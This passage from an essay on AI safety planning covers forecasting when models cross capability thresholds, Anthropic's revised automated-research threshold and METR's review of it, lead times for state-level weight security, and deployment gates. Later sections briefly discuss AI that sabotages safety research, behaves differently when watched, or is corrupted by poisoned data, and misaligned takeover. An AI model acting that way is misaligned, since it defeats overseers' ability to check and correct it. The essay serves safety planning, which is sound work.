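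How early a company can set such targets varies by safety measure. It can set security targets years ahead, because the attackers already exist and RAND has sorted them by skill. Targets for misuse filters are harder to set because new models bring new kinds of use and new jailbreaks, but a company can specify the required resistance to attack before anyone knows which filter will provide it. Targets for evidence of alignment can be set least far ahead, because researchers do not yet agree on what to measure. For the later thresholds, an accurate roadmap would mark this evidence with a red cell and give a date by which someone must at least propose a driver.

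## Measuring and forecasting when a threshold will be crossed

The semiconductor planners chose a year for reaching 0.1 microns and worked towards it, whereas AI developers have to estimate when their models will cross a capability threshold. They can extrapolate trends in general capability, but these trends measure something broader than the hazard. Tests of the dangerous ability itself measure the hazard more closely but mostly show where the current model stands. Expert forecasters can combine trends with test results and allow for what both leave out, though they did this badly in 2026.

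### Two trend lines

METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. The newsletter Understanding AI lists the estimates for successive models: 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The time horizon doubled about seven and a half times in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, or once every 4.7 months.

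The other widely used trend comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. In September 2026 Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best.

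Time horizon estimates have become much less precise as the horizons have grown. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had guessed how long humans would take instead of measuring it. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

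### From a trend to a range of dates

Suppose that in February 2026 a planner decided that some hazard would become plausible once the time horizon reached a working month, or 167 hours. (The figure is only for illustration.) The first thing to work out is how many doublings separate that target from the 12 hours of Opus 4.6:

log₂(167 ÷ 12) ≈ 3.8

Next, the planner needs a doubling time. *METR Time Horizons* contrasts METR's original estimate of 7 months with about 3.5 months for more recent models. Multiplying each by 3.8 gives 13 months at the faster rate and 27 at the slower one. The planner then repeats the sum for both ends of the confidence interval:

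| Time horizon in February 2026 | Doublings needed | Date if doubling every 3.5 months | Date if doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 hours | 1.3 | June 2026 | November 2026 |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 5.3 hours | 5.0 | July 2027 | December 2028 |

The dates span two and a half years. In the middle row, the choice of slope moves the date by 13 months. At the faster rate, uncertainty about the starting point moves the date by a similar amount, so measuring today's models better would narrow the range about as much as settling which slope is right.

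Planning for a hazard should give more weight to the early dates in this range, because an early arrival does much more damage than a late one, whereas a company planning a product might reasonably use the middle. Even the early dates assume a constant doubling time, but the doubling time will shrink if AI is speeding up AI research.

### Why an index cannot date a hazard

Even a perfect forecast of the ECI would not be enough to predict when a company's model could help someone make a weapon. The index combines many abilities, while each hazard depends on a few of them and on circumstances outside the model, such as whether an attacker can get materials. A model with a single ECI score can therefore be at different levels for different hazards. For example, OpenAI judged Astra to be Critical for cybersecurity before it had put any model at that level for biology.

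Some abilities also improve faster than others. Developers train models with reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks in METR's November update that depended more on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

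Models improve fastest on tasks where success is easy to check. Hacking resembles these tasks because a break-in to a computer system either works or fails, whereas choosing a research direction has no such clear result. A forecast based on a general capability index could therefore put the date for a cyberattack hazard too late and the date for fully automated research too early.

The gap between benchmarks and ordinary work can be very large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons derived from ECI scores with figures OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the derived horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the faster rate above and almost three years at the slower one.

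Naam takes this as evidence that the famous forecasts are far too aggressive. It is decent evidence about messy office work but much weaker evidence about hazards, because an attacker can pick the tasks that suit the model, try many times and keep only the successes.

An index is most useful when combined with a test of the hazard. If earlier models began to pass the test at a certain index score, a planner can estimate when the next models will reach that score. The estimate depends on a handful of models and on the assumption that two models with the same score are equally dangerous.

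### What tests and experts add

Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to tell from tests even whether a model has crossed a threshold. Until October 2024, its policy relied on tests specified in advance. It then decided that these tests could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and began to require an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold then in force for automated research. It determined that Opus 4.6 had not, but admitted that such decisions were more subjective than it would like. It had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. A company that does this can be less exact in forecasting when a threshold will be crossed, because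 it takes the precaution before it knows whether it is necessary.

Anthropic's evidence that month included a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the resulting risk report and objected to the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and their framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish it. It asked for leading indicators, measurements that change before a threshold is crossed, which a roadmap also needs.

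Expert forecasters have recently expected capabilities to arrive later than they did. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th-to-80th-percentile range of about 15 to 40 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, so Cotra had already allowed for some acceleration. Within weeks METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Even if horizons then doubled only every seven months, they would reach about 34 hours by the end of December, and at the faster rate they would reach 96. On 5 March Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative.

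Other well-informed people made similar mistakes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Averaging several forecasts that are wrong in the same direction does not cancel their errors, so it makes sense to plan from the early end of the experts' range as well, although one bad year is a short track record.

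### A threshold with a moving definition

A forecast date also depends on what counts as crossing the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the best example, because the company has rewritten it several times as its models approached it.

| Version | In effect from | What counts as crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Two separate thresholds: fully automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically accelerating the rate of effective scaling |
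| 3.0 | February 2026 | The test for acceleration is whether AI can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | The same test, with the clarification that it concerns progress in overall AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Either models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or Anthropic observes or expects a doubled rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research |

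A company can test whether a model can do entry-level research as soon as the model is ready, but it has to measure a doubled rate of progress over a period of time. If Anthropic had to observe a full year of doubled progress before acting, its safety measures would be a year late. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) avoids this delay with the words "observe or expect", which allow a forecast to trigger the threshold. In the securities filing of 10 November that Zinner quotes, the company announced, based on what it expected from future models, that it had met the threshold. However, outsiders cannot check an expectation as they can a measurement.

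Doubling a rate of growth also means something stronger than it may seem to. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which developers use 3 times as much computing power and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient. Together these give a 9-fold gain in "effective" scale. Twice the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, and

9 × 9 = 81

so the gain has to be 81-fold, not 18-fold. An 18-fold year would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate.

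If computing power still grows 3-fold, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from a similar speed-up of two to three times in algorithmic progress and estimates how much faster the researchers must be working. Research takes both labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally and computing power is fixed, output is proportional to the square root of labor. Doubling output then takes four times the labor and tripling it takes nine, which gives Cotra a range of four to nine times. Cotra's final guess is about ten, because the easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster.

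This is why the clarification in version 3.1 mattered. Under the reading that Anthropic rejected, the company would have crossed the threshold as soon as its researchers became twice as productive, which probably happened first. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) estimates that, if the new code was as good as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though not all of Kwa's colleagues at METR agree.

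In version 3.4, Anthropic also clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools only kept progress at its old pace, even if progress would have slowed sharply without them. Anthropic wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace may stay steady. The company concedes that this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

The choice of baseline is also debatable. Anthropic compares current progress with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. A planner who used a slower historical period as the baseline would conclude that the threshold was crossed earlier.

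None of these revisions was obviously meant to postpone the threshold, and allowing an expectation to count can bring it forward. Still, a roadmap should record which definition each date uses, so that readers can tell whether a date changed because the models improved or because the company edited its policy.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had unusually good access to the evidence on this threshold. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held some fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

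The central measurement used Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only uncertainty in the models' scores. Other reasonable choices about the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

The unreleased models were important to this result because, as Mowshowitz notes, anyone who looked only at the public models could still describe the data as a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) explains that METR could also see when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, which is the date an AI roadmap needs.

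Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up by October 2026, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

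Anthropic's staff said in an informal poll, taken by emoji reaction, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That is close to Cotra's figure of ten, but METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

There are good reasons to doubt that the rate had doubled in the policy's sense. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4 times. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains. METR also noted that its estimate could be too high if the historical rate was unusually slow, and the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate, not a typical one. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment and was writing personally, read the same public evidence and concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Earlier that week the company had written only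 that it "may imminently meet" it. Both readings are defensible, because the estimate is so close to two and its error range is so wide. When it is this unclear whether a threshold has been crossed, a roadmap should treat it as crossed, because the safety measures have to be ready in either case.

Readers cannot go much further than this on their own, because much of the evidence is not public. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers go faster. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which an outsider would need to forecast when the next threshold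 will be crossed. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR found no bottleneck holding back the company's progress, but the public has to take that largely on trust.

METR also criticised Anthropic's August risk report, which it thought understated the acceleration overall. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the public version that the speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

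An estimate of about 1.97 means that the company may already have reached the threshold. A planner told only "not yet" could think there is still time and make very different decisions. Developers could avoid this problem by publishing the estimate and its range alongside their conclusion, which would reveal little about how they train their models.

### Safety buffers

Developers do not test continuously, so a model could cross a threshold between tests. To prevent this, a company can use a safety buffer, which means acting while its models are still too far below the threshold to reach it before the next test. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, the combination of computing power and algorithmic efficiency in the 81-fold example.

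Setting such a buffer requires knowing what a model with six times the effective compute could do. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not confidently predict this anyway. It had relied on observation and rough estimates. The company thought the risk was minimal while capabilities grew smoothly, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

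The 2024 policy replaced the fixed number with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change a model's performance. It required comprehensive assessments after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of improvements made after a model's initial training. Anthropic said the previous three-month interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over good testing.

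Version 3.4 has no numerical buffer. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it must produce an extra analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

A fixed testing interval gives less protection when progress speeds up, as Anthropic's own illustrative numbers show. At 9-fold growth a year, effective compute triples in six months, which is within a sixfold buffer. At the doubled rate of 81-fold a year, it grows 9-fold in six months and passes the sixfold mark after about five. A company that doubles its pace therefore has to test twice as often to keep the same protection. The 30-day rule helps only partly, because the 30 days start when the company recognises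 the greater risk, which may be some time after employees have begun to use the model.

### How often to redo the dates

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show compliance with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories already agree to define tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier that their existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys and forecasts made together with other developers. Developers must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties. They must also leave a safety margin that allows for, among other things, improvements in capability after an assessment.

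A table like the one for the 167-hour target would be a reasonable start on this duty, if the developer could justify the link between the target and the hazard. The Code also requires developers to reassess their safety frameworks at least every twelve months. That is a sensible legal minimum, but forecast dates need updating much more often, because Cotra's forecast needed correcting after seven weeks.

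Industry roadmaps could look 10 to 15 years ahead because the products they covered changed slowly. The chipmakers revised theirs about once per three-year generation. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Not every release is a new generation in the chipmakers' sense, but an AI roadmap revised with each release would need new dates roughly every three months.

It would also need them whenever a clearly more capable model enters internal use or the company changes the definition of a threshold. If the pace of progress has doubled, three months now bring as much change as six did before, so Anthropic's limit of six months between risk reports is too long for this purpose.

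Roadmaps also need a shorter horizon for calendar dates, because a date for a capability threshold more than about two years away means very little. In the worked example, the range was two and a half years wide even though its latest date was less than three years away. Planners would do better to list later thresholds in their likely order, each with the test result or index score that should prompt them to give it a date.

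## Working backward from a threshold to a start date

A forecast of when a model will cross a threshold is also a deadline for the safety measure that goes with it. To find out when work on the measure has to begin, a planner counts backward:

latest start = forecast crossing date − lead time − margin

The crossing date is the first day employees use a sufficiently capable model, because harm can begin then. Lead time runs from the first day of work on a measure to the day it is in operation, so it includes testing. The margin allows for mistakes in these two numbers.

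Suppose that a company expects a model to cross the threshold in 18 months and needs 14 months to build the measure. With no margin, it could wait four months before starting. Adding a six-month margin gives 18 − 14 − 6 = −2, so the company should have started two months ago. It then has to make up the two months by working faster, choosing a simpler measure or holding the model back.

### The critical path

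Most safety measures consist of several tasks, some of which can't start until others finish. One example is securing a data centre well enough to protect a model's weights against the best state hackers. The durations below are invented, but the tasks resemble those in real proposals.

| Task | Duration | Has to wait for | Latest start before the crossing, with no margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and make chips with built-in protection | 30 months | Nothing | 36 months |
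| Construct the building | 20 months | Nothing | 26 months |
| Recruit and vet staff | 12 months | Nothing | 18 months |
| Install everything and test it against simulated attacks | 6 months | All the other tasks | 6 months |

The chips and the final tests form the critical path, so the lead time is 36 months. Paying the builders to work faster would not shorten it. Getting the chips sooner could save up to ten months, after which the building would become the bottleneck.

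This arithmetic is too optimistic when the durations are uncertain. If the first three tasks all start on their latest dates, and each has an independent 50% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all three do is only one in eight. Starting the shorter tasks early improves those odds, often with little extra effort.

Some work can't start early, however much a company spends. A company can build misuse filters before a new model exists, but it can't test how well they protect that model until training has produced something to attack. If the tests take two months, they will finish two months too late for a company that wants to use the model on the day training ends.

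### When both dates are uncertain

In practice the crossing date and the lead time are both guesses. Suppose the company still expects the crossing in 18 months, with a standard deviation of 8 months, and a lead time of 14 months, with a standard deviation of 5. (A standard deviation of 8 months means that the true date has about a two-in-three chance of falling within 8 months of the estimate.) If both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution and are independent, the slack is also normal, with

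mean = 18 − 14 = 4 months

standard deviation = √(8² + 5²) ≈ 9.4 months

The measure is late if the slack is below zero, and the chance of that is about 34 percent even though the schedule seems to have four months to spare. Cutting the chance to 5 percent takes a mean slack of 1.645 × 9.4 ≈ 15.5 months, so the company, which in this example is starting today, should have started 11.5 months ago. The 5 percent is arbitrary, and the right figure depends on how bad the harm would be and how much would be lost by waiting.

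If capability progress doubles in speed, the expected time to the crossing and its standard deviation both halve. METR's estimate that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast makes this a realistic case. What happens next depends on whether safety work speeds up too:

| Case | Expected crossing | Expected lead time | Mean slack | Chance of being late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 18 months | 14 months | 4 months | 34% |
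| Capability progress twice as fast | 9 months | 14 months | −5 months | 78% |
| The same, with safety work 1.5 times as fast | 9 months | 9.3 months | −0.3 months | 53% |
| The same, with safety work twice as fast | 9 months | 7 months | 2 months | 34% |

Safety work has to speed up as much as capabilities do just to keep the odds where they were.

Using a normal distribution makes the calculation optimistic, because projects overrun by a year more often than they finish a year early. It also assumes that the requirement stays the same and that the finished measure works.

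The independence assumption can be wrong in either direction. If AI progress brings the threshold forward and also speeds up safety work, the two dates move together. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the slack drops to 7 months and the chance of being late to 28 percent. But an early crossing could also make the work take longer, for instance because a more capable model needs stronger filters, or because a race with competitors pulls engineers onto other projects. A correlation of −0.5 raises the chance to 36 percent. These chances are fairly close, but keeping the risk to 5 percent requires 11.5 months of slack in the first case and almost 19 in the second.

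### How long ASL-3 took

Few real lead times are available for the formula. The best public record concerns ASL-3, the package of misuse filters and security controls that Anthropic defined in the first version of its policy in September 2023. The company published a non-binding plan for these protections in October 2024 and activated them in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.

That is 20 months from definition to operation, and seven months from the public plan to operation. The lead time is probably somewhere in between, since by October 2024 Anthropic's teams were already building the misuse safeguards and many of the security controls were in place. A planner who allowed seven months for a similar package would start too late.

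Anthropic also narrowed the security standard only about a week before activation, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The 20 months therefore produced a somewhat smaller set of safeguards than Anthropic had been planning a month earlier.

ASL-3 was also the easy case. Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, wrote in *The Checklist* (2024) that ASL-3 security was not far from familiar industry practice, and he expected the next level to be about as much as the company could do without seriously disrupting its research. So 20 months is better read as a minimum for later levels than as an average.

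### Security against states

Security against states has the longest lead times of any measure on the roadmap. RAND (2024) interviewed experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, then set out five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Level 4 is meant to protect against the ordinary operations of leading state hackers, while level 5 should stop most of the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares such a top-priority operation to a thousand experts working for years on a budget of up to a billion dollars.

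RAND thought that companies could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year. Level 5 was "currently not possible" in 2024, and RAND expected that some of the work, such as rethinking how data centres are built, might take years. RAND generally advises companies to finish one level before paying for the next, because costs rise steeply. But a company that has to climb several levels within a few years should use critical-path reasoning and start the slow items from the higher levels at once, alongside the work on the lower ones. A company still at level 3 may therefore already need to be talking to chipmakers about level 5.

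Estimates of the lead time for level 5 vary:

- A summary of the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* gives a possible five years of research and development, though a summary is weak evidence.
- Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme of two to three years. Nevo, who worked on the RAND report, warns that if national security depended on such protection tomorrow, the United States would still be years away from having it.
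- The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from AI companies, started in March 2025 and is aiming for 2028 or 2029, which is roughly three to four years.

Whichever figure is right, the work is probably late. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), one of the SL5 Task Force's leaders, said that the effort needed to happen within one to two years and was "probably about three years late". Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier developers were then finishing level 2 and moving to level 3. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force considers it likely that, on the default path, automated AI research will arrive before level 5 does.

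Thiergart and colleagues name a company approaching fully automated AI research as a primary case for level 5. Anthropic has already announced, based on models it expects to build, that it has met its threshold for automated research. If level 5 is ready in 2028 or 2029, the formula gives a slack of about minus one to minus three years. A company that thinks level 4 is enough for this threshold, as Google DeepMind's framework recommends, would be less late.

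The task force splits the long lead time into two stages. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to do the slow work now, so that they could switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to. Their first draft standard therefore concentrates on facilities, hardware and organisational skills that no one can add at short notice. For example, security features in AI chips take years to develop, and a customer has to influence the chipmaker before the design is final.

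Splitting the lead time makes the forecast less important. The company needs a rough forecast, years ahead, to justify the preparations. It needs a good one only for the final switch, which would slow its researchers down. Even so, the time horizon has recently doubled every 3.5 months, and at that rate it would double almost twice in six months, so the company would have to decide while its models were still well short of the threshold.

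Nevo suggests a similar hedge for secure data centres. Before anyone spends tens of billions of dollars on full-scale ones, the government would pay for small pilot facilities that could run models but not train them. The pilots would test the design and could also house a model in an emergency, if it turned out after training to need much better protection than it had.

### Lead times that nobody can estimate

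Planners know what a finished secure building requires and can use past projects to roughly estimate how long the next one will take, though it may still run late. Research into an AI model's goals has no such record, because nobody has yet produced the result that the later thresholds require. A lead time of "14 months, give or take 5" for this research would imply precision that planners don't have.

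The level 5 work contains both kinds of task. RAND tried to leave out measures that needed novel research, but Thiergart and colleagues could not avoid them entirely. They want companies to screen incoming data for material planted to corrupt a model, but acknowledge that current defences don't stop sophisticated attackers and that protection will need breakthroughs. RAND's experts disagreed even about the endpoint. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operations.

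When research may fail, the planner needs a second number, the chance that it ever succeeds. Suppose that this chance is 60 percent, and that if the research does succeed, it takes as long as the measure in the earlier example. The chance of having the measure on time is then

0.6 × 0.66 ≈ 0.40

Starting 11.5 months earlier raises this to 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. Starting even earlier cannot raise it above 0.6. A company that accepts only a 5 percent risk of being late would need another way to meet the requirement.

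Time spent without a result is also informative. With these numbers, the team has a 30 percent chance of succeeding in the first 14 months, a 30 percent chance of succeeding later and a 40 percent chance of never succeeding. If 14 months pass with no success, the chance that the approach will ever work falls to

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.4) ≈ 0.43

After 14 months of work, the researchers in this example have less reason to expect success than when they began, whereas a builder is usually closer to finishing after that long.

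### Parallel approaches and when to drop them

The usual answer is to run two approaches at once. If each has a 60 percent chance of eventually working and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.4² = 84 percent. But independence is hard to achieve in alignment research. Two tests that both assume a model behaves the same way whether or not it detects that it is being watched will probably fail together, in which case the second adds little. A planner should prefer approaches that rest on different assumptions, even if one looks weaker by itself.

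The chance of success instead falls when a measure needs several advances at once, which Garcia and Bray point out can happen with a difficult target. If a measure needs two independent breakthroughs, each with a 60 percent chance, the chance of getting both is 36 percent.

Garcia and Bray want decision points for picking a winner or dropping a candidate, and the scheduling rule can supply the dates. Suppose that a company hopes to show that its models have no dangerous goals. If this fails, it will fall back on severe limits to what the models can reach, which would take 9 months to set up. With the threshold 24 months away and a margin of 5 months, the fallback has to start by

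24 − 9 − 5 = month 10

By month 10, the researchers must therefore show that their work is on course by passing a test that the company chose at the beginning. If they fail, the company starts building the fallback. The researchers can carry on and may still succeed, but the deployment plan no longer depends on them. Without a date set in advance, a team can easily keep asking for another three months until the fallback is late too.

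The last fallback is to stop, which also takes preparation. *The Checklist* includes getting ready to pause development and deployment with no guarantee of when they could resume. Bowman thought that in the worst case a pause could threaten the company's survival, and that planning ahead might make the difference in whether it recovered. Promising investors revenue from a model that hasn't been tested makes a pause more expensive for the company.

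### Plans that use stages instead of dates

Some planners tie tasks to stages of capability so that they don't have to predict when a threshold will be reached. Bowman's *The Checklist* has three chapters. In the first, models cannot yet replace a human in every job that can be done remotely. In the second, they can, and they start to speed up AI research. In the third, they are broadly superhuman. The first chapter contains most of the tasks, including tests for the next two security levels, evidence for safety cases, and forecasts of when each risk will emerge and when each safety measure could be ready. The third contains none, because Bowman expected that the company would have succeeded or failed by then.

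A more recent plan comes from the circle around the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Ryan Greenblatt and a colleague drafted a supplementary alignment roadmap for a less favourable situation, where a responsible company is only 1 to 12 months ahead of its rivals. It has four phases:

- **Preparation** lasts until AI triples the effective labour in AI research, or can do nearly all of a fairly senior research engineer's job.
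- In the **second phase**, the company guards against models that may be secretly working against it, while getting as much safety research out of them as it can.
- It **pauses** when models are capable enough to take over AI research and safety research, and spends most of its lead on making them trustworthy.
- It then **hands over** the management of further AI development to them.

The two plans are similar, but the newer one is more explicit about margin, the time a company can wait before a rival overtakes it. In the worked example, delaying crossing the threshold by one month would cut the company's chance of being late from 34 to 30 percent, and a 12-month delay would cut it to under 5 percent. The outcome could thus depend on the size of the company's lead, which the safety team doesn't control. Greenblatt and his colleague call their roadmap a very rough draft and think a takeover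 by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely result of following it.

Stages have an advantage over dates because a task tied to a stage moves automatically when progress speeds up. They also suit thresholds that are too far off for a calendar date to be useful. But a stage is a safe trigger only if the time from the trigger to the threshold is longer than the task's lead time. If a task begins two doublings of the time horizon before the threshold, there are 14 months to complete it when the horizon doubles every seven months, but only seven months when it doubles every 3.5. Seven months would be just enough for the task force's six-month switch to level 5, but far too little to design a chip.

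*The Checklist* lists the very strongest security, level 5, under the second chapter, when the weights would be among the most valuable objects in the world. Bowman warned that this chapter could end abruptly. If level 5 takes three years or more, the work has to begin in the first chapter. Bowman's general advice about preparing early implies this, but the list doesn't show it. A stage-based plan should therefore give both the stage at which each slow measure must work and the earlier stage at which somebody must start on it.

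Planning in stages also means assuming that risks will arrive in a predictable order. For this reason, Bowman took the list of goals more seriously than the division into chapters. That caution was justified, because OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity but not for biology.

### Counting on AI to do the safety research

Both plans assume that AI will shorten the lead times. Bowman called the second chapter "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", and expected that any adequate safeguards for superhuman models would probably exist because AI had sped up safety research. Under the scheduling rule, this means planning on a lead time that is too long today but will become short enough later.

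In one version of Greenblatt's estimate of the effect, safety research speeds up by the speed-up in AI research labour raised to the power 0.6. Safety research therefore goes 3^0.6 ≈ 1.9 times as fast when AI triples research labour, and 15^0.6 ≈ 5 times as fast at a 15-fold speed-up. Greenblatt's average over that range is about 3. If the same rule held for rates of progress, doubling the rate of capabilities progress would speed up safety work by a factor of 2^0.6 ≈ 1.5, as in the third row of the table above, where the measure is late slightly more often than not. This is a guess about a period that has barely begun, but it illustrates why a large speed-up in safety research can still leave a company worse off.

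Safety research may lag because much of it is hard to check, and models improve fastest on work that is easy to check. Some safety work is easy to check. For example, Anthropic could score its automated search for jailbreaks by counting successes. It is much harder to check whether a model's good behaviour in tests will carry over to untested situations. However, Greenblatt's roadmap suggests that safety research may gain more from extra labour than capabilities research does, because it depends less on computing power.

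AI won't shorten some parts of the lead time much. Suppose 6 of the 14 months go to construction, deliveries and decisions that people insist on making themselves. If AI doubles the speed of everything else, the lead time falls to 6 + 8 ÷ 2 = 10 months, not 7. Even if everything else took no time, the lead time would still be 6 months. The fixed share is probably larger for level 5 security, because it depends on buildings and chips.

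The help may also come too late. A model good enough to do alignment research can probably speed up AI development too, so safety work would speed up just as the deadline starts moving closer. Greenblatt's roadmap addresses this with the pause, during which the company keeps its best models working on safety but stops making them generally more capable. Without a pause, the plan depends on safety research finishing before capabilities reach the threshold, even though the same models are speeding up both.

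The most serious objection to relying on AI for safety research is that the AI may itself be misaligned. It could do poor work on purpose or help build a successor that shares its goals, and people who rely on it because they can't do the research fast enough themselves will struggle to notice. Bowman replies that alignment needn't be perfect at this stage, since people would not yet trust AI with the most dangerous decisions and would probably catch bad behaviour before it became a catastrophe. This argument is plausible for models whose work experts can follow, but it weakens as the work gets faster and harder to understand, which is also when the plan depends on it most.

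A cautious schedule would leave AI help out of the base case and add it only for tasks where the company has already measured a speed-up. If that schedule fails, the company finds out while it still has time to change something else. The main scenario in *AI 2040* changes the crossing date. According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, the aim is to replace a race with roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development. A later crossing date would give even slow research a chance, but no single company can delay it for its competitors.

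## Deployment gates

A roadmap records when a safety measure should be ready, and a deployment gate determines what happens to the model if the measure isn't ready. Manufacturers used gates long before AI developers did, mainly to avoid spending money on products that would fail.

### Stage gates and readiness levels

Robert Cooper, a Canadian researcher on product development, described the best-known version, the stage-gate process, in a 1990 article. A project goes through stages such as scoping, development, testing and launch. At a gate before each stage, the team meets the managers who control its budget and presents the types of results agreed in advance. The managers compare these with set criteria, then continue the project, stop it, put it on hold or send the team back for more work. Later stages usually cost more, so an early stop saves the most money. Cooper later complained that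 managers at many companies hardly ever stopped a project once it was under way.

A gate needs a standard of proof, and technology readiness levels are a common one. NASA began developing this scale in the 1970s. At level 1, researchers have observed a basic principle; at level 6, a prototype works in a realistic environment; and at level 9, the technology has worked in real missions. A company could rate safety measures in the same way. A jailbreak filter that has only passed its inventors' own tests might be at level 4, and one that has protected a public product for a year might be at level 9. A new attack could lower the filter's rating, which rarely happens with hardware such as a rocket valve.

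In ordinary product development, the company bears most of the losses from its own mistakes, such as approving a product that nobody wants. But if it approves an AI model that helps someone make a weapon, outsiders suffer most of the harm, whereas if it holds back a safe model, it bears much of the cost itself. An AI gate therefore needs firmer rules than Cooper's for when the evidence is incomplete.

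### The five parts of a gate

Any gate has five parts:

- a trigger, the event that brings a model to the gate
- the evidence that the developer has to produce
- a person or body that decides whether the evidence is good enough
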